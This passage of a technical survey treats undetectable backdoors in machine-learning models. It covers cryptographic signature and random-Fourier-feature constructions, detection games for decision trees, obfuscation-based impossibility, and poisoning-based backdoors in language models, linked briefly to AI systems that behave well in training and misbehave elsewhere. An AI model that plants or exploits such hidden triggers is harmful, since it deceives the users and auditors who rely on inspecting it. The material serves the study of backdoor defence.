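A defender without the private key can't find any input on which the original and backdoored models differ, even by reading the backdoored model. Seeing triggered inputs doesn't help either, because each signature is valid only for its own input. The proof's only assumption is that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The attacker must control the finished model but doesn't need access to the training data.

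The construction works for any kind of model, but for a tree the supplier has to deliver a program that runs the signature check alongside the tree. The check can't be part of an ordinary tree of manageable size. If it were, some leaf would stand for "valid signature", and anyone could forge a signature by reading the conditions on the path to that leaf and writing an input that meets them.

Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the check from someone who reads the model, so the buyer may well notice that something is wrong. But further training does not necessarily remove the check. They show that any neural network can be rebuilt as three copies of itself that vote on the answer. Changing a single weight then never changes the answer, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent leaves the network unchanged.

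### Hiding the key in random numbers

The white-box construction concerns random Fourier features, a fast approximation to the RBF kernel. The model is

h(x) = the sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)).

Honest training draws the vectors gᵢ from a normal distribution and the offsets bᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1. It then keeps them fixed and trains only the weights wᵢ, as in a linear classifier.

The attacker picks a secret vector k and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ · k is very close to a half-integer, such as −1.5, 0.5 or 3.5. Adding k to an input then reverses the sign of every cosine:

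cos(2π(gᵢ · (x + k) + bᵢ)) ≈ −cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)).

For example, if gᵢ · x + bᵢ is 0.1, the cosine is about 0.81. If the key adds 3.5, the cosine becomes about −0.81. When every term changes sign, so does the sum, and the model gives the opposite answer unless the input was extremely close to the boundary. The same key would also turn an approval into a refusal.

The vectors gᵢ lie in thin, evenly spaced layers along the direction of k, which is why cryptographers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes". They look normal in all other directions. A defender who doesn't know k would have to search all possible directions for the one with layers.

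Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an efficient test for the layers would give efficient quantum algorithms for two well-known problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One is to estimate the length of the shortest vector in a lattice, and the other is to find a full set of short vectors. They assume that at least one of these problems has no efficient quantum algorithm.

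The attacker only has to control the random numbers used in training. The training data and algorithm can be what the client ordered, so a proof that the supplier ran the right program on the right data would not expose the backdoor. The client could prevent the backdoor by supplying the random numbers. For small models, a client who has the data could also choose the random seed, repeat the training and compare the results.

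This backdoor uses the same key for every input, so anyone who sees one application before and after the change can subtract the original from the changed version to get the key, then trigger the backdoor at will. The backdoor also doesn't suit columns with categories or yes-or-no values, because the key consists of precise amounts added to numerical features.

The result doesn't cover an ordinary RBF SVM, which compares inputs with stored training examples and has no random vectors to tamper with. Random forests do use random numbers to choose rows and features. A supplier could train forests with many seeds and keep the most useful one, but there seems to be no proof that this could create a reliable hidden trigger.

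### A working version, and doubts about the assumption

*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) builds the backdoor with standard Python libraries. The model had 64 input features and 1,200 random features, and the key changed 10 of the input features. Clean accuracy was 68.8%, against 68.4% for a model without the backdoor. The key reversed 86.9% of predictions, while a random key of the same kind reversed 48.9%. Moving the values of gᵢ · k closer to half-integers raised the true key's rate to at least 99.8%.

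Collins and colleagues ran six statistical tests, three on the random vectors and three on the model's outputs, and none flagged the backdoor. This is weak evidence that the backdoor is undetectable, because none of the tests searches for a direction with layers, as a determined defender would. They also compared two clean models and found no significant difference, but that shows only that the tests don't raise false alarms. They don't claim that the layers are hard to find at this size, since the proof applies only as the dimensions grow. They also note that a defender who logs inputs might notice the same offset recurring.

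There is now some reason to doubt the lattice assumption. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematical foundations of two post-quantum encryption standards, as Sandle (2026) reports in *Q&A*. According to Jungco (2026), in *Claude Finds a Theoretical Post-Quantum Attack*, Anthropic's AI model Claude found the attack, and the current standards still hold. An efficient quantum algorithm for both of the general lattice problems would remove the basis of the backdoor proof. Even then, the backdoor could still be undetectable for defenders with ordinary computers, because a later proof, which Collins and colleagues cite, bases the hardness of finding the layers on a classical assumption. The signature backdoor doesn't depend on lattices.

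Extending white-box undetectability to larger neural networks has been difficult. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the original method needs a single layer of weights drawn from a known random distribution. Later constructions scramble a whole network with a cryptographic tool called indistinguishability obfuscation, but *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes them as far from practical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) is one recent attempt to hide backdoors in image classifiers that someone else has trained.

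### Averaging over nearby inputs

A defender can try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues propose adding random noise to the input many times and averaging the model's outputs. If the outputs lie between −1 and 1 and the noise has standard deviation σ, the averaged model h̃ satisfies

|h̃(x) − h̃(x′)| ≤ (e√2/σ) · ‖x − x′‖ ≈ 3.8 · ‖x − x′‖ / σ.

A trigger that moves the input only a short distance therefore can't change the output much. This guarantee holds for every kind of model, including trees, because the defender only needs to query the model. About 1,000 queries are enough to estimate the average to within 0.1 with a probability of almost 99%.

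The noise reduces accuracy. The white square moves a digit image by a distance of up to 3. Guaranteeing that the output changes by at most 0.4 would require a σ of about 29, and noise that large would obscure an image whose pixels range from 0 to 1. Less noise may work in practice, but without this guarantee. An attacker who knows σ can also choose a larger trigger.

### A game about one input

Christiano and colleagues describe a game in which the attacker can change the model in any way, but the defender only has to judge inputs as they arrive.

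1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest model f from an agreed class, such as decision trees with at most s leaves.
2. Chance draws one input x* from that distribution. This is the trigger, which here means one complete input instead of a pattern.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored model f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, and it may disagree with f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
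4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a new random input, or f* with x*. The defender can read the model and see its answers to further random inputs, and must decide which case it is.

The attacker knows the defender's method in advance. A class of models is defendable if some method still wins with high probability whenever ε is small enough.

The random draw in step 2 is essential. Suppose a clean fraud detector is a tree with a special branch that catches one rare kind of fraud. If the attacker could choose the trigger before choosing the models, the backdoored model could be the same tree without that branch. A claim involving that kind of fraud would then land in a common leaf, and nothing in the tree would look unusual. Christiano and colleagues rule this out by drawing the trigger after the attacker has fixed f.

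This also makes the game easier for the defender than most real attacks. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) notes that the attacker has no influence over the trigger. Random selection would not typically produce a digit with a white square or a loan request for exactly 20,137, so the theorems below don't directly cover such triggers. Christiano and colleagues were thinking of a different application, an AI system that cooperates during training and misbehaves elsewhere, and they acknowledge that the random trigger is a flaw in that analogy too.

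### Relearning the model

If ε is small enough, a defender with unlimited computing time can win the game for any class of models by learning a new model from the suspicious model's outputs.

1. Collect the model's answers to about 1/(5ε) random inputs.
2. Use only these answers to predict the answer for the input in question.
3. Repeat this with new samples and take a majority vote.
4. Flag the input if the vote disagrees with the model.

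The backdoor affects so few inputs that at least 80% of the samples contain none of them. The predictions therefore mostly follow the honest model. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε, where d is the VC dimension, the measure of complexity that also limits how much a model can memorise. They also prove that no method can reduce the error by more than a constant factor.

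For a linear classifier with 100 yes-or-no features, the VC dimension d is 101. If the backdoor changes at most one in a million answers, the defender fails at most 0.15% of the time. The method can also be fast, because every class with an efficient learning algorithm is efficiently defendable. Linear classifiers have such an algorithm when some linear rule fits the data perfectly. That condition is met here because the data are labeled with the suspicious model's own answers, and the model is itself a linear rule.

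### Flagging a triggered input in a tree

Christiano and colleagues found a method for detecting backdoors in decision trees that needs no relearning. Their Theorem 6.1 applies to trees over yes-or-no features when every combination of values is equally likely and the number of leaves is polynomial in the number of features. The defender examines only the path that the input follows through the tree, which takes about as long as classifying the input once.

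The rule is to count the different features that the path tests. If the count is D, a random input reaches the same leaf with probability 2⁻ᴰ. The defender flags the input if

2⁻ᴰ ≤ δ/s,

where δ is the acceptable chance of an error.

Suppose an honest loan tree checks whether an applicant has a job and then whether they own a home. Each of its four leaves receives a quarter of the applicants. The attacker wants the tree to approve one randomly chosen applicant whom it currently refuses, while changing almost no other decision. The attacker can replace that applicant's leaf with 16 further checks, each on another feature. The tree then approves applicants who reach these checks only if all 16 results match the chosen applicant's, and otherwise refuses them as before.

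The new tree has 20 leaves, and the backdoor changes the answer for one in 2¹⁸ (262,144) applicants. If δ is 5%, the limit δ/s is 1/400, so the defender flags every applicant whose path tests at least nine features, including the chosen applicant, whose path tests 18.

False alarms are rare because a small tree can't send many inputs to rarely reached leaves. A leaf behind nine tests receives at most one applicant in 512, so an honest tree with 20 leaves sends at most 20/512 of applicants, or about 4%, to such leaves. The honest tree in the example has no such leaves.

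The attacker could also rearrange the whole tree instead of adding a branch, so the general proof compares the leaves that x* reaches in f and f*. Each tree gives one answer throughout a leaf. Since the trees disagree on x*, they disagree on every input that shares both leaves with it, and these inputs can make up at most a share ε. If the two paths test D and D* features, an input needs to match x* on at most D + D* features to share both leaves. Therefore

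2⁻ᴰ · 2⁻ᴰ* ≤ ε.

Because x* is random, its leaf in the honest tree is probably a common one, with a share above δ/s. If ε is below (δ/s)², its leaf in the backdoored tree must then have a share below δ/s, so the defender flags x*. In the loan example, ε is below this limit if the attacker changes fewer than one answer in 160,000.

### Why the method fails for circuits

The same task can be impossible for more powerful models. Christiano and colleagues consider Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which can perform any efficient computation on inputs of a fixed length. They assume that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. An obfuscator rewrites a program without changing its behaviour, so that no efficient algorithm can determine which of two equivalent programs it started from.

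The honest model f uses a secret key to compute answers that look random. The attacker obfuscates f before the game begins. After seeing x*, the attacker replaces the key with a "punctured" one, which gives the right answer for every input except x* and reveals nothing about the answer at x*. The attacker then writes the wrong answer for x* into the program and obfuscates the program again.

A third program, which uses the punctured key but stores the right answer for x*, shows why the defender fails. It behaves exactly like f, so the defender can't distinguish their obfuscated versions. It differs from f* only in the stored answer, and without the full key the defender can't tell the right answer from the wrong one. Therefore, no polynomial-time defender can distinguish f from f* noticeably better than by guessing at random, even though they disagree on a single input.

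The defence for decision trees works because the path an input takes through the tree shows how the tree reached its answer and how rare that path is, while an obfuscated circuit reveals neither.

### Learning the rule from examples

After an attack, a defender may have some inputs known to contain the trigger. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that the defender can use them to train a detector if the attacker planted the backdoor through the labels of poisoned training data. Such an attack trains the model to recognise the trigger from labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used, both with and without the trigger, can repeat that training to obtain a model that recognises triggered inputs.

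Poisoning of this kind therefore can't plant a rule that is too hard to learn. An attacker who wants a signature as the trigger has to write the signature check into the model. The proof covers trees and forests because it makes no assumption about the type of model. However, Kaneko ran experiments only on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In those experiments, a secret that the models could learn could also be recovered, while one based on a hard lattice-type problem could be neither planted nor recovered.

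The theorem applies only when the poisoned examples come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the attacker will use the backdoor. It doesn't cover attacks that optimise the poisoned inputs in other ways, and it doesn't specify how the defender gets the examples.

### Four tasks for a defender

These results don't contradict the proof by Huang and colleagues that extracting a rule from a tree ensemble is NP-hard, because the tasks and the models differ.

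| Task | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a model has a backdoor, using queries only | any | impossible if one-way functions exist (Goldwasser and colleagues) |
| Decide the same with the parameters and training data | random Fourier features | impossible under the lattice assumption (Goldwasser and colleagues) |
| Flag one triggered input | single tree, uniform inputs, random trigger | about one evaluation (Christiano and colleagues) |
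| Flag one triggered input | polynomial-size circuits | impossible with one-way functions and obfuscation (Christiano and colleagues) |
| Find an unknown trigger in the model file | tree ensemble | NP-hard in the worst case (Huang and colleagues) |
| Learn the trigger from labelled examples | any, if planted through labels | as many examples as the attacker used (Kaneko) |

"Impossible" here means impossible in polynomial time.

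Finding an input that produces a given answer is easy in a single tree, since the defender can pick a leaf with that answer and read the conditions on its path. In a forest, several trees have to give that answer, and the conditions on their paths may conflict. The hardness proof relies on these possible conflicts, because its forest outputs yes only if every small tree's condition holds.

The same arrangement can check a digital signature. Goldwasser and colleagues note that any signature scheme can be rewritten so that checking a signature consists of many tests, each on a few bits, all of which must succeed. Each test fits into a small tree. The forest combines these trees with others that always vote no, whose number is one less than the number of tests, so it approves an input only if the input contains a valid signature.

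A defender who reads every tree in this forest still can't feasibly find a trigger, which is an input that the forest approves. But recognising a trigger takes only one evaluation, because the forest rejects every random input and any approval is therefore suspicious. The forest would be useless as a loan model, because it rejects everyone without a signature. Whether a forest could hide such a check and also make sensible decisions is a separate question.

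### What remains unproved for forests

The rule for single trees doesn't carry over to forests, because an input can reach common leaves in every tree and still be part of a very rare combination. For example, a forest could have 20 trees that each test whether a different feature matches the trigger, and 19 trees that always refuse. A majority vote approves only when all 20 features match, which happens for about one random input in a million. Yet every leaf that a triggered input reaches receives at least half of all inputs.

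Looking at an input's joint path, meaning all the leaves it reaches, doesn't solve the problem in this example. Huang and colleagues start their extraction by flagging inputs whose joint paths are unusual compared with the training data. Here, the roughly one million joint paths are all equally likely, so an ordinary input's path is as rare as the trigger's. On real data, many inputs may share similar paths, which gives the method a better chance, but there is no proof that it works.

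Christiano and colleagues describe a similar obstacle for Boolean formulas. In their example, the backdoored formula differs from the clean one on only one input, but at each of its steps, every possible combination of incoming values occurs on at least an eighth of random inputs. Checking the steps one by one would therefore miss the backdoor. Rewriting the formula in a simpler form reveals it, so a defence for forests might also have to simplify the model first.

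The relearning method works for forests if the defender has unlimited time. For forests of 100 trees with 20 leaves each, on 100 yes-or-no features, counting the possible forests shows that their VC dimension is below 20,000. A defender could therefore win at least 95% of the time if the backdoor changes fewer than about one answer in six million. But the general method takes exponential time, and no efficient version for forests seems to be known.

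Christiano and colleagues leave open whether circuits of logarithmic depth are efficiently defendable. A voting forest of polynomial size can be rewritten as such a circuit, so a proof that these circuits are defendable would show that the forests are too. Because forests are a narrower class, they could still be defendable even if the circuits were proved not to be.

### Real data

The theorem does not cover even a single tree on real data. When features are numerical, the number of tests on the path to a leaf is a poor measure of how rarely inputs reach it. Very few inputs may reach a shallow leaf if it covers only one exact loan amount, for example. A defender can instead measure the share of clean data that reaches each leaf, as in leaf pruning.

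Half of the proof still works with this change. If a tree has at most s leaves and the defender flags only leaves that each receive at most a fraction δ/s of clean inputs, false alarms affect at most a fraction δ of clean inputs, whatever their distribution.

The guarantee that the defender will catch the trigger is harder to keep, because it requires the features to be independent, or nearly so. Suppose half of all applicants own a home, almost all homeowners pay property tax, and nobody else does. An honest tree approves homeowners, while the altered tree approves people who pay property tax. Both trees have only common leaves, but they give different answers for the rare homeowner who pays no property tax. This breaks the inequality in the proof but doesn't refute the theorem's conclusion, because a random draw would seldom pick that homeowner as the trigger. Christiano and colleagues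 suspect that similar fast methods exist for other models that give one answer per region, perhaps even on non-uniform data, but nobody seems to have published an extension of the theorem.

Backdoor leaves are harder to detect in practice when trees are large. The MNIST trees that Huang and colleagues edited had more than 3,000 leaves on average. With 3,130 leaves and δ at 5%, the defender should flag leaves that receive fewer than about one image in 63,000. MNIST has only 60,000 training images, so the defender could not reliably tell a backdoor leaf from an ordinary rare one by counting the images that reach each leaf.
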